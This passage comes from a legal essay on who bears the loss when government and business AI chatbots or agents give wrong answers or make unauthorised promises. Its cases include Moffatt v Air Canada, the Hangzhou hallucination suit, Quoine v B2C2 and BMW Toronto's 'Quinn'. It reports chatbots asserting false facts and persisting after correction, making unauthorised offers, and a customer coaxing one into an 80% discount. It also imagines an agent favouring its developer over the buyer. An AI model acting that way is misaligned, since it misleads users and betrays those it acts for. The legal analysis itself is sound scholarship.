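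The majority accepted that this might seem unfair, but thought such a situation was "unlikely to arise very often". They added that an agency would usually need evidence to show that its letter did not reflect a real conclusion.

Justice Kerr, dissenting, would have asked whether the agency was following its normal practices and whether the world at large would understand its action as a decision. Celantano had been assigned the request, had power to grant it and had meant to send a letter about it. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error and signs it without checking. In Kerr's view, an official should not be able to disown such a letter by pointing to private thoughts that the recipient could not have known. This would not protect people who relied on a letter from someone with no apparent authority over the matter, just as they could safely ignore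 a tax demand from a dog catcher.

Kerr also argued that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when computers increasingly make decisions without human thought. His argument is the better one for AI. Celantano's letter was a rare accident, but a language model composes every reply without an official reaching a conclusion about it. Under the majority's test, the less an agency's staff had to do with a chatbot's answer, the more easily the agency could disown it. The test could occasionally help citizens too. If nobody had considered an automated refusal, it might not be a decision either, and the agency would still have to decide the application.

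The judges never ruled on whether the letter created a contract or an estoppel. They had raised these possibilities themselves at the appeal hearing, but held that it was too late for Pintarich to rely on them. Kerr thought the new arguments had potential merit. After the High Court refused to hear a further appeal that October, the Tax Institute (2018) published a critical account of the case, which described the debate about what counts as a decision as intellectually engaging but of no practical help in running a modern tax system.

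### Statutes that treat a computer's decision as an official's

Australia's Parliament can avoid the problem by declaring that a named official has made any decision a computer makes. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) counted 46 instances of legislation that authorise automated decisions, including a social security provision from 2001. According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which advises officials who commission new laws, a system needs express statutory authority to make an administrative decision under legislation. The statute must also identify, by position or title, a person ultimately responsible for the decision.

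A 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disabled Australians' support, went further. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) describes a provision that lets computer programs act even where the law requires "a state of mind being formed", and treats their actions "for all purposes" as those of the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme. Under this wording, the agency could not disown an approval just because no human had thought about it. Parliament passed an amended bill on 19 August 2026, according to the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026).

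The provision was designed for systems much simpler than a chatbot. Before a program can exercise judgement, the chief executive must publish rules in the form of a decision tree. The program might approve a cheap piece of equipment that is on an approved list and fits the person's existing plan, but it must send any case outside the rules to a human. A letter like Pintarich's could still cause trouble, because nobody had authorised the use of its template to cancel interest.

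An approval might not be final either. The chief executive could replace a computer's decision that was not "correct or preferable" and backdate the replacement to the day of the original. This wording seems to let the agency withdraw a mistaken approval after someone had relied on it, although the memorandum presents the power as a safeguard for participants. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, urged Parliament to allow substitutions only where they would not make a decision less accurate or violate human rights. They also thought computers generally should not exercise discretion unless the result clearly benefits the person affected.

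Australia still has no general statute on automated decisions, although the royal commission into Robodebt proposed a consistent legal framework in 2023. Robodebt was an unlawful scheme that used automation to claim debts from people who had received welfare payments. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) would require human oversight of high-risk decisions and a fast right to review. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own framework.

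### Automated guidance that simplifies the law

These statutes would do little for someone misled by a chatbot that only explains the law, because an explanation usually isn't a decision. The law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky studied such tools across the US federal government from 2019 to 2023. They call the main problem "simplexity", which they define as presenting the law clearly and simply without drawing attention to its complexity or changing the law to reduce that complexity (Blank and Osofsky, 2025, *Simplexity*).

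Blank and Osofsky (2023) examined Emma, the immigration service's virtual assistant, and the Interactive Tax Assistant, which answers taxpayers after asking them a series of questions. They found that Emma simplified technical information and answered some questions too narrowly. A system that never makes up information can therefore still mislead people if the officials who wrote its answers left out exceptions.

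*Exceptional Cases* (Cauble, 2025) discusses an example from other scholars' work, in which a recent graduate with a job at a large company uses the Interactive Tax Assistant to check whether the cost of an MBA would be tax-deductible. The guidance can be more favourable than the law, so the graduate might enrol, claim the deduction and later have to repay the tax saved. The opposite mistake is harder to detect, because a taxpayer who is wrongly told that an expense is not deductible will probably never claim it, and so will never have a dispute that could reveal the error.

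The graduate would have little protection. They would still owe the tax, usually with interest. A federal statute requires the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to cancel a penalty caused by its own erroneous written advice, but only if the taxpayer asked for the advice in writing. The Interactive Tax Assistant carries a notice that its answers are not advice of this kind. The graduate could still argue against a penalty by claiming that they acted reasonably and in good faith.

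This fits poorly with how people use the tool. Taxpayers may rely more on automated guidance than on a leaflet because the guidance seems tailored to their circumstances, according to the tax law blog Procedurally Taxing's summary of Blank and Osofsky's argument. People who cannot afford an adviser are also the most likely to depend on automated guidance. *The Inequity of Informal Guidance* (Blank and Osofsky, 2021) considers adding warnings and links to the formal law, and changing the rules on when taxpayers may rely on informal guidance. Warnings would be cheap, but they would mostly help people who could understand the formal law once they found it.

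### Chatbots that gave citizens wrong answers

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners follow the city's rules. The following March, the news site The Markup found that it was telling users that landlords could refuse tenants who paid with housing vouchers and that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, both of which are illegal. The city kept the chatbot online and strengthened its warnings. Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, said that he planned to scrap it.

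Honouring those answers would have harmed people who had never used the chatbot. A restaurant owner who kept workers' tips could argue that the city should not fine them for following its advice. But the workers would still be entitled to their money, and neither the city nor its chatbot could give it away.

Malaysia withdrew its MyGOV AI chatbot in 2025 and brought it back in August 2026. The new version could retrieve a user's government records but still got some basic answers wrong, as SoyaCincau's *MyGOV AI chatbot is back but it gets some answers wrong* (2026) reported. Access to records makes a wrong answer more persuasive. A driver who asks about unpaid fines and is wrongly told there are none will assume the system has checked. That driver would have a good argument against any extra penalty for late payment, but probably not against the original fine.

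In the United States, President Trump launched a chatbot on America.gov on 29 September 2026. It greeted users with "Whatever you need from government, start here", according to New Vision's *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). An English court might regard that invitation as a reason to protect people who accepted it. Under *Richmond*, the invitation would not help someone claiming money that Congress had not authorised. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, found that the chatbot answered questions about the 2020 election for some users and refused to for others. If its answers about benefits varied in the same way, a claimant would need a record of the exact reply they received.

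### PMX AI and Sabah's revenue claim

PMX AI, the short-lived double of Malaysia's prime minister, made a remark about a much larger sum, the federal grant owed to Sabah, a state on Borneo. The country's constitution sets the grant at two-fifths of the growth since 1963 in the federal government's net revenue from the state. The two governments have argued for decades about what is owed, and in October 2025 a court in Sabah ordered them to review the grant.

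Even if PMX AI had clearly said that Sabah would receive the full two-fifths, the statement would almost certainly not have bound the federal government. If PMX AI spoke only for Anwar's party, the government had promised nothing. If it spoke for Anwar as prime minister, he could not have settled the amount alone, because the constitution requires the two governments to review the grant together. Malaysian courts recognise legitimate expectation, but it cannot replace a procedure that the constitution requires.

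Sabah's government would also struggle to show that it had reasonably relied on the remark, since it has its own lawyers and was already in a public dispute over the money. An ordinary user in Sabah would have no claim because the grant belongs to the state. The remark could embarrass the federal government in negotiations, but Sabah's legal case rests on the constitution.

### Who should bear the loss

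The case for protecting citizens is that the government chose to use the chatbot, can test it and usually saves money by not employing people to answer questions. The government can also spread the cost of a mistake across all taxpayers, whereas a misled citizen may lose a home or a year's income. If agencies never pay for wrong answers, they have less reason to correct them.

The case for protecting public funds is partly democratic. When the government pays out because of a chatbot's error, it spends money that the legislature meant for something else, and other people who were equally ineligible but never asked the chatbot would get nothing. The judges in *Richmond* also feared endless litigation over "both real and imagined claims of misinformation". They warned that the government might respond by giving the public less information, even though most of the information it provides is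 valuable.

False claims about what an agency said are less of a worry with AI, because the agency can keep a transcript of every conversation, which it rarely could with advice given at a counter. But honouring errors could cost much more, since one error can reach thousands of people before anyone notices. Some users would certainly try to cheat by talking a benefits chatbot into promising them money. A transcript would usually reveal this, and a court should not protect someone who did it.

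Much of the conflict disappears if the government compensates people for what they lost by relying on an answer, without having to provide what the answer promised. The 58-year-old widow should not receive a pension that the statute denies her just because a chatbot led her to expect it. If she gave up her job because of its answer, she has a good claim to some of her lost wages. On this measure Richmond might have received little, because in 1986 he earned about $7,400 more than his average for the previous four years, well above the $3,993 he lost. US courts cannot order such payments from the Treasury without authority from Congress, so Congress would have to create the scheme.

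Penalties and interest are an easier case. A government that fines someone for following its chatbot's advice profits from its mistake, and it can cancel the fine without giving the person anything the law reserves for others. Promises an agency had the power to make, like the one in Pintarich's letter, should usually bind it once someone has reasonably relied on them. The legislature has already allowed that outcome, so the agency cannot argue that keeping the promise would override the law.

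## When a firm is bound by a deal its AI agent makes

When a firm's AI agent makes a bad deal, the firm can seldom argue that the law forbade it, which is the argument that defeated Richmond, the Navy welder. A shop, for example, can usually sell at any price it likes. The firm has to argue instead that there was never a contract, or that a mistake undoes it.

Pintarich lost on the reasoning that a letter settles nothing if no official reached a conclusion. That reasoning won't help the firm much either, because courts in common-law countries mostly judge contracts by what a reasonable person would have understood from each side's words and conduct. A car dealer who writes "It's yours for $9,000" has made an offer, even if the dealer privately meant to think about it overnight.

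### Two ways to hold the firm to the bargain

A customer can argue that the AI's message was the firm's own offer or acceptance, as a signed quotation would be. The customer can also argue that the AI had apparent authority, as a human sales agent can.

The idea that a machine can deliver its owner's offer is much older than AI. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), the English judge Lord Denning said the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by presenting it as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by paying. In 2007 the English High Court applied similar reasoning to insurers whose software priced and issued policies without human involvement. The insurers had set the criteria and invited brokers to use the software, so each policy bound them even when they did not know about it.

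Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every American state has adopted, an "electronic agent" is a program that someone uses to start or answer transactions without a person reviewing each step. Section 14 allows two such programs to form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or saw the terms. A program can also form a contract with a human who is free to refuse and has reason to know that going ahead will complete the deal. The drafters assumed that programs would follow preset instructions, but in their commentary they anticipated software that learns and left courts free to interpret the definition to cover it.

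UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, published the Model Law on Automated Contracting with a guide. The Model Law is a template that countries may enact, and it expressly covers such software. Under Article 5, a court cannot refuse to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on whom an automated system's output is attributed to. Without an agreement, it is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", and an unexpected result alone does not change this. The guide avoids calling AI systems "autonomous" because the word might imply that they have a will of their own.

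These texts remove an objection to automated contracts, but they don't make every message an offer. The customer must still show that the words were definite enough and that a reasonable person would have understood them as a commitment. The construction company's "We will pay you in instalments" would probably fail this test because it gave no amounts or dates. A firm might also argue that it used its chatbot to track parcels, not to sell anything, so it never used the system "for that purpose".

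Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, apparent authority requires that the customer reasonably believe the chatbot has authority, and that this belief be traceable to something the firm itself said or did. A firm that puts a chatbot on its sales page and lets it quote prices does much to create that belief. Hinojosa argues in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that branding, an official customer-service role and conversational assurances are enough to make reliance reasonable, and that the firm should bear the risk because it chose and controls the system. This argument is persuasive for ordinary questions and prices, but less so for unusual concessions, because a logo doesn't show which concessions the chatbot is authorized to make.

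The agency analogy and the instrument view can lead to different results when an AI describes its own powers. Suppose a garden centre's parcel-tracking chatbot offers a customer a half-price shed and adds, "My manager has approved this." A human agent cannot create apparent authority just by claiming to have it, so on the agency analogy the claim gives the chatbot no authority. On the instrument view, everything the chatbot says is the firm's own statement, so the garden centre itself has told the customer that the manager approved the price. A court could avoid this result by asking whether a reasonable customer would expect a parcel tracker to sell sheds. That is essentially the test for apparent authority, and it seems a sensible limit on the instrument view.

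### When the customer knows the price is wrong

A firm can escape some bargains by showing that the other side knew the firm had made a mistake. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), sellers of hare skins quoted a price per pound when they meant a price per skin. Traders normally priced skins by the piece, and the parties had negotiated on that basis, so the English court held that the buyer could not reasonably have thought the sellers meant the price they quoted. Singapore's courts reached a similar result in the *Digilandmall* case, in which a website offered laser printers for S$66 instead of S$3,854 and a group of buyers ordered more than a thousand.

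The mistake generally has to concern the terms of the deal. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer bought new oats, apparently thinking they were old. The English judges said a seller could stay silent about such an error unless the seller knew the buyer thought the contract promised old oats. By the same logic, a customer who buys from a chatbot at the stated price doesn't have to warn the firm that it has overestimated its stock.

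In Singapore, a contract is void if the other party knew the firm was mistaken about its terms, and deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowing. If the other party only should have known, a court may set the contract aside only if that party also behaved unconscionably. American law is more generous to the firm. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the firm may be able to escape the contract if the other party had reason to know of a serious mistake about a basic assumption, unless the firm bore the risk of that mistake.

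Article 8 of the Model Law contains an optional rule for AI that countries can adopt. Under this rule, a customer may not rely on an automated action if the firm could not reasonably have expected it and the customer knew, or should have known, that the firm did not expect it. If a firm's chatbot has given discounts every week for a year, the firm can hardly claim that it could not have expected the next one.

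When a human buys from an AI agent, courts can simply ask what the buyer knew. Finding the relevant knowledge is much harder when software acts for both sides.

### Whose knowledge counts when two programs trade

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and placed about 98% of the exchange's market-making orders, the standing offers to buy and sell that keep a market working. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but failed to update the program that placed those orders. The program stopped, and the exchange's list of open orders shrank over the next six days. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, might not be able to repay their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

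That price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had written its software to default to a price of 10 bitcoin per ether if it found too few orders to calculate one. The market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would normally have fetched about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breaking the exchange's rule that filled orders were irreversible.

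In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal upheld B2C2's contract claim. The judges held that a contract arose when one algorithm accepted the other's offer, even though no human knew that the trade would happen or on what terms. They also found no mistake about the terms, because both programs had worked as designed. The two customers who traded with B2C2 had wrongly assumed that the exchange would function properly. That was a mistake about the circumstances, much like the racehorse trainer's mistaken belief in *Smith v Hughes* (1871) that the oats he was buying were old.

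The majority also considered whose knowledge would have counted if there had been a relevant mistake. For deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input, they looked to the programmer. They asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he had set it to take advantage of that person. A court could also consider what he learned later, up to the moment of the trade, because otherwise a trader could discover an error and leave the program running to profit from it.

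Boonen passed this test. He had lowered the fallback price from "a very high number" to 50 bitcoin and then to 10, and the trial judge accepted that he had set it mainly to keep the software running and protect his firm. The morning after the trades, he sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority held that the email showed only what he knew after the trades.

Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what Boonen, or anyone in his position, would have thought if he had known the circumstances of the trades, and Boonen's email made the answer obvious. Mance wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", and that people who trade through them do not agree to be bound by every malfunction. He would have allowed the trades to be set aside under equity, a more flexible body of law that can protect third parties. B2C2's software had already resold nearly a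 third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges, but nobody argued that this prevented Quoine from cancelling the trades.

The majority's approach provides certainty, which traders on an exchange with a no-reversal rule have some reason to expect. But the approach doesn't fit a language model well, because nobody programs each of its prices as Boonen programmed his. Suppose a manufacturer's sales agent misplaces a decimal point and offers £50 valves for 50p, and a builder's AI purchasing agent orders 10,000. The engineers who set up the purchasing agent never thought about valves. If only their knowledge at that time counts, the builder keeps the windfall. Under Mance's test the manufacturer would probably win, because any human buyer would have seen the error immediately.

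The majority did not decide how its rule would apply to such systems. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* focuses on that problem, especially for AI that runs without human supervision. Article 8 of the Model Law does not resolve the problem either. The builder "knew" of the error as soon as someone opened the invoice, but the article doesn't specify when that knowledge must exist.

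The purchasing agent's records may be important. If its log contained the line "price appears to be an error, ordering maximum quantity", the manufacturer could argue that the builder should be treated as knowing this. A firm shouldn't be better off because nobody read the log. Agency law usually treats what a human agent learns on the job as known to the principal, so a court would have a ready analogy.

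### The Hangzhou chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

In most disputes so far over an AI's promises, the other party has been a human. In China, a man surnamed Liang accepted a general-purpose chatbot's user agreement and began using it in March 2025. On 29 June he asked it about applying to a university, and it gave him wrong information about one of the university's campuses. After Liang corrected it and complained, the chatbot still said that the campus existed and that it would pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if its answer was wrong. When he gave it admissions information from the university's website, it acknowledged the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

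Liang sued the company that had developed and operated the chatbot for 9,999 yuan and lost. The court announced the result on 29 December 2025, although some accounts date the judgment to January 2026. Neither side appealed. The judgment was still unpublished in February 2026, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), written by two lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons. The fullest summary of the reasoning is in Song and Wu's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026).

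Liang's argument about the promise depended on whether it was a *declaration of intent*, the civil-law term for an expression of will meant to have legal effect, such as an offer. The court gave four reasons for holding that it was not the company's declaration:

- An AI has no legal personality, so it cannot be the company's agent, representative or messenger.
- The company had not used the model as a tool to set or communicate any intention to pay.
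- Neither general social attitudes nor trading customs made it reasonable to rely on a randomly generated promise.
- Nothing showed that the company had ever indicated that it was willing to be bound by what the model generated.

The court then considered whether the company was liable for the wrong information. It applied the ordinary rule in Article 1165 of China's Civil Code, which requires fault, and rejected the stricter liability for defective products. The court classed the chatbot as a service because the chatbot had no single specific use and no workable standard for inspecting its quality. The judges added that its answers were not usually highly dangerous, that the company had limited ability to foresee or control them, and that strict liability might hold back the industry.

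Liang claimed financial loss, not injury or damage to property, so he had to show that the company had breached a duty of care. The court described three duties. A provider must strictly screen out content that the law prohibits. It must warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and give a specific warning when important interests are at stake. It must also take industry-standard measures to make answers more reliable, though it doesn't have to guarantee their accuracy.

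The court found no fault, because the company had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window, and had used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. The court also found no proof of loss. Liang said he had missed a chance to apply to the university and had spent money checking the facts and pursuing his claim, but he produced no evidence of this. He had spotted the error during the conversation, and the judges concluded that it had not materially affected his decisions about applying.

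### Whether a sales agent's promise would also fail

The Hangzhou result would probably not hold for a firm's own sales agent. Of the court's four reasons, only the lack of legal personality applies equally to every AI, and that reason is weak, because a vending machine has no legal personality either and its owner is still the seller of the drinks.

The other three reasons depend on what the company was using the AI for. A shop that connects a model to its price list and has it quote prices to customers is using the model to communicate offers. By inviting customers to order through the model, the shop indicates that it will honour those orders. People have been buying from automated systems for decades, so customers can reasonably rely on an ordinary quotation. Under Article 48 of China's E-Commerce Law, a contract that a party makes through an automated information system has legal effect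 for that party.

An AI sales agent could still make promises that would not bind its firm, for the reasons the Hangzhou court gave. If a shoe shop's agent promised a customer 100,000 yuan for any mistake about sizes, no trading custom would support the promise, and the shop would have done nothing to suggest that it paid such compensation. The hard cases will involve promises close to the firm's usual business. An AI offered a Chinese security guard 100,000 yuan to sign his poetry with its company and proposed a signing date, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*. If the company had been a publisher using the AI to find new writers, he would have had a serious argument that the offer bound it.

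### BMW Toronto's offer for a used car

In 2026 Zack Giacomelli's BMW X3 needed major repairs. The car was already at BMW Toronto, which had sold it to him used in 2023, so he asked through an online form whether the dealership would buy it back. He got text messages in reply from "Quinn", which he did not know was a chatbot. Quinn offered him C$27,162.79, the amount he still owed on the car.

Giacomelli asked for about $28,000. The chatbot replied that this "sounds reasonable" and suggested they "lock it in" at 3:30 that afternoon, according to Yakin's *A BMW dealer let an AI run negotiations*, which draws on a report by the Canadian broadcaster CBC. A human salesperson then called to say that there was no offer and that the car was worth about $20,000 to the dealer. The dealership reinstated the original offer after CBC contacted it, according to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub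 your toe* (2026). The sales manager blamed an employee, whose data entry had apparently led the chatbot to treat the loan balance as the purchase price.

Giacomelli would have had a strong case on authority. The dealer had used a representative with a human name to answer an enquiry about selling a car, discuss the price and make appointments. Customers expect someone in that role to be able to make an offer.

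It is less certain that there was a contract. In common-law countries a counter-offer normally ends the offer it replaces, so after Giacomelli asked for $28,000 he could no longer insist on $27,162.79. He would have had to show that "sounds reasonable" accepted his new figure. The dealer could argue that they were still negotiating and would have settled the terms at the appointment. Giacomelli could answer that the price and the car were already fixed and the appointment was only for completing the sale. The words "lock it in" could support either side.

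The dealer's argument about mistake looks weaker. The offer was about 36% above what the dealer says it meant to pay, and a seller could easily attribute that to a generous dealer or a strong market. The offer matched Giacomelli's debt to the cent, which might have made a suspicious person wonder, but a dealer could have chosen to clear a customer's loan. The dealer also had the car in its workshop, so it could not say that Giacomelli knew more about the repairs than it did.

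Yakin compares the dispute to the *Moffatt* case about Air Canada's chatbot. The comparison is only partly right, because the tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages for a misleading statement and did not enforce a bargain.

### The 80% discount from a small British firm

A customer had a much weaker case in a dispute known only from a post on a Reddit legal advice forum on 6 February 2026, which Hinojosa summarises. The customer talked to a small British firm's chatbot for about an hour and persuaded it to create a discount and keep increasing it. At 80%, the chatbot produced a coupon code. The ordering system rejected the code, so the customer typed it into the comments on an order worth more than £8,000 and paid a deposit. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit.

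The title of the post does not make clear whether £8,000 was the price before or after the discount. If it was the price before, the customer expected to pay £1,600 and the firm stood to lose £6,400 of revenue. If it was the price after, the full price was £40,000.

The firm never gave the chatbot permission to offer discounts, so the customer would have to rely on apparent authority or argue that the offer was the firm's own. Either argument might work for a 10% discount that the chatbot offered unprompted, because shops often give new customers one. But the customer pressed for more for an hour, which suggests they were testing what they could get the chatbot to offer. The ordering system also rejected the code, which was a further warning that the firm had not approved it.

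Even if a reasonable person would have believed the discount was real, the firm could argue that this customer did not. An English court would probably treat the case like the hare skins case. Acceptance was also a problem, because the customer only put the rejected code in the comments, while the system took a deposit on an order at whatever price it had displayed. The parties may never have agreed on a price.

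Hinojosa argues that firms should generally keep their chatbots' promises, but accepts that the customer's behaviour makes this dispute easier to resolve than most. These positions are consistent because the doctrine of apparent authority protects reasonable reliance, so it can bind firms to their chatbots' ordinary offers without rewarding people who keep prompting a chatbot until it offers what they want.

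### Keeping a deal that the AI had no power to make

If the British firm had cashed the deposit and shipped the goods after reading the chat, it would probably have ratified the discount and been unable to demand the other 80% later. Under the Restatement (Third), a principal must ratify the whole deal or none of it, so the firm couldn't have kept the sale while rejecting the discount.

A principal is generally not bound by a ratification it made without knowing the important facts. Suppose a chatbot sells a £900 sofa for £90, and an automated warehouse system sends it out that night. The delivery doesn't show that anyone at the firm approved the price. If a manager sees the order a week later and does nothing because the customer has left a good review, the firm will find it much harder to object.

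On the instrument view, a firm doesn't need to ratify its AI's acceptance, because that acceptance was already the firm's own. The firm's later conduct would still be useful evidence of what it thought it had agreed to. BMW Toronto's decision to honour its offer is weak evidence, since it first denied that there was an offer and changed its mind after CBC called. A court could easily see the decision as a settlement to end bad publicity.

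### Amazon v. Perplexity and the shopper's own agent

Buyers also use AI agents. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose agent can log in to a user's Amazon account, compare products and place orders. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that the agent broke Amazon's terms of service and disguised its requests as ordinary browsing. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep the agent off Amazon's site while the case continued, but the order never took effect because Perplexity appealed.

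The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, overturned the order on 4 August 2026. Amazon had relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 anti-hacking law that bans unauthorised access to computers, and on a similar Californian law. The case depended on who had accessed Amazon's computers, which Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes as a new question. According to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia, one judge suggested at the hearing that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity" and that Perplexity then goes in.

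The court decided instead that the user is the one accessing Amazon's site. It described the agent as "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes" (quoted in Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026, *Who's Really at the Keyboard*). The judges relied partly on how Comet worked. The user's device sent information about the screen to Perplexity and received instructions back, so Perplexity's servers never connected directly to Amazon's. A court might therefore decide differently about an agent that ran entirely on its developer's servers.

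The ruling does not extend the instrument view to contract law. The judges were interpreting the word "access" in an anti-hacking law, and they decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on that point. They left Amazon free to pursue claims in contract and tort. Who accessed an online shop is also a separate question from what that person agreed to buy.

Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. Suppose its user had asked it only to compare prices. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the user accessed the grocer's website. Whether the user must pay for the eggs is a separate question, and apparent authority might not answer it. If the bot's requests looked like ordinary browsing, the grocer thought it was dealing directly with the user and had no belief about any agent's powers. The grocer's better argument is that the order was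 the user's own, because it came from the user's account and used the user's saved card. The high price gave the grocer no reason to suspect a mistake, since some people pay a lot to have eggs delivered.

The terms attached to a purchase can cause more trouble than the price. In *Contracting By Agent*, Patel (2026) gives the example of a household agent that buys a replacement product whose terms make it a recurring subscription. The user authorised a purchase but never saw the page that mentioned the subscription. Courts have often enforced standard online terms because the customer had a chance to read them. Patel thinks this justification is weaker when only software visited the page, though judges will still hesitate to strike out standard terms for that reason alone.

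It can also be unclear when the user agreed. A user might tell an agent in March to buy a printer once the price falls below $200. If the agent buys one in June, after the shop has shortened its returns period, the user may have agreed in March, by giving the instruction, or in June, through the agent's click. It seems better to apply the June terms, because the shop offered no others in June and could not have known about the March instruction. By asking the agent to wait, the user also accepted some risk that the terms would change.

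An agent may also favour the company that made it. Riedl and Desai imagine one that finds the same item at $450 and $425 and buys the more expensive one because its developer has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty to the buyer. An innocent seller could usually still enforce the sale at $450, which was within the buyer's $500 limit, and the buyer would have to pursue the developer for the extra $25. If the seller had paid the developer to send buyers to it, the buyer would have a much stronger reason to challenge the sale itself.

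## When a firm is liable for its AI's false statements

A customer who can't hold a firm to its AI's promise may still recover money because the AI gave false information. The sum is usually different, because a court enforcing a promise tries to put the customer where they would have been if the words had been true, while a court compensating for a false statement tries to put them where they would have been if the AI had not made the statement.

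Suppose a gallery's chatbot tells a customer that the artist signed a print, and the customer pays £1,000 for it. The print turns out to be unsigned and worth £700, while a signed copy would have been worth £1,500. If the gallery promised a signed print, it owes £800, the difference in value between the print it promised and the one it delivered. If it is liable only for giving false information, it owes £300, because the customer would otherwise have kept the £1,000 and not bought the print. The customer doesn't always recover more by enforcing the promise. If signed copies had been selling for only £900, the gallery would have owed £200 for the broken promise but still £300 for the false statement.

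Liability can also depend on fault. A gallery that breaks a promise generally has to pay even if it was careful, but a claim for *negligent misrepresentation* requires that the gallery made a false statement without reasonable care, and that someone reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result.

### Moffatt's claim against Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduced rate after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to another page of the website, where Air Canada stated that it did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back at the ordinary fare and applied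 for the discount, but Air Canada refused.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that the airline owed a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer. The chatbot's statement was easy to prove false because the airline's web page contradicted it and an employee had conceded by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

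Rivers had very little evidence about whether Air Canada had been careless. The airline did not explain what kind of chatbot it used. Rivers found a lack of reasonable care mainly because the airline could not explain why its web page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one against the other. This comes close to treating a false answer as proof of carelessness. A firm with good test results and a record of correcting errors would have a stronger defence. In the Hangzhou case, warnings and technical precautions helped to clear the developer.

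Air Canada's best argument against reliance was that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by clicking the link. Rivers still found the reliance reasonable, because a customer has no way of knowing which part of a company's website is accurate. This seems right, because someone who has just received a direct answer has little reason to check whether the same company contradicts it elsewhere.

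The calculation of the loss is more debatable. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare. Without the chatbot's answer, Moffatt would have kept the money and missed the trip. But Moffatt did take the flights, so a court would have to subtract their value from the price paid. Arguably they were worth the full fare, in which case Moffatt lost nothing. Rivers instead valued each flight at the bereavement fare, which an Air Canada employee had put at about C$380 before taxes and charges. The airline offered no evidence of a different figure. The award therefore gave Moffatt roughly the same amount as enforcing the chatbot's statement as a promise would have.

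Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The damages should have been C$20 higher based on the decision's own figures. The two tickets cost C$1,640.36, but Rivers added them up to C$1,630.36 and also overstated the reduced price of the outbound flight by C$10.

### The argument that the chatbot was a separate entity

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot. Rivers read this as suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot just a part of the website and the airline responsible for all the information there, which is the instrument view in its simplest form.

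Air Canada's argument would also have failed if Rivers had treated the chatbot like a human agent. Firms are usually liable for what their employees tell customers in the course of their work. If an employee at an Air Canada ticket desk had given Moffatt the same answer, the airline could not have avoided liability by arguing that the employee was a separate person.

The decision carries limited weight as a precedent. The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia, and its rulings do not bind the courts. Rivers decided the case without an oral hearing. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada relied on terms in its tariff, the contract for its domestic flights, but never produced the relevant part. A better-prepared company might have won on the contract or on the question of care. It would have had more trouble winning on the separate-entity argument,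 which did not fail for lack of evidence.

### The German clinic whose chatbot invented specialist titles

According to the law firm Härting, Aesthetify GmbH is run by two doctors known in Germany as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, and offers laser, Botox and similar treatments. On 3 April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on the company's website whether the two doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It said yes and offered an appointment. In reply to two more questions it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and in "aesthetic treatments". Neither doctor had trained as a specialist, and the last two titles do not exist in Germany.

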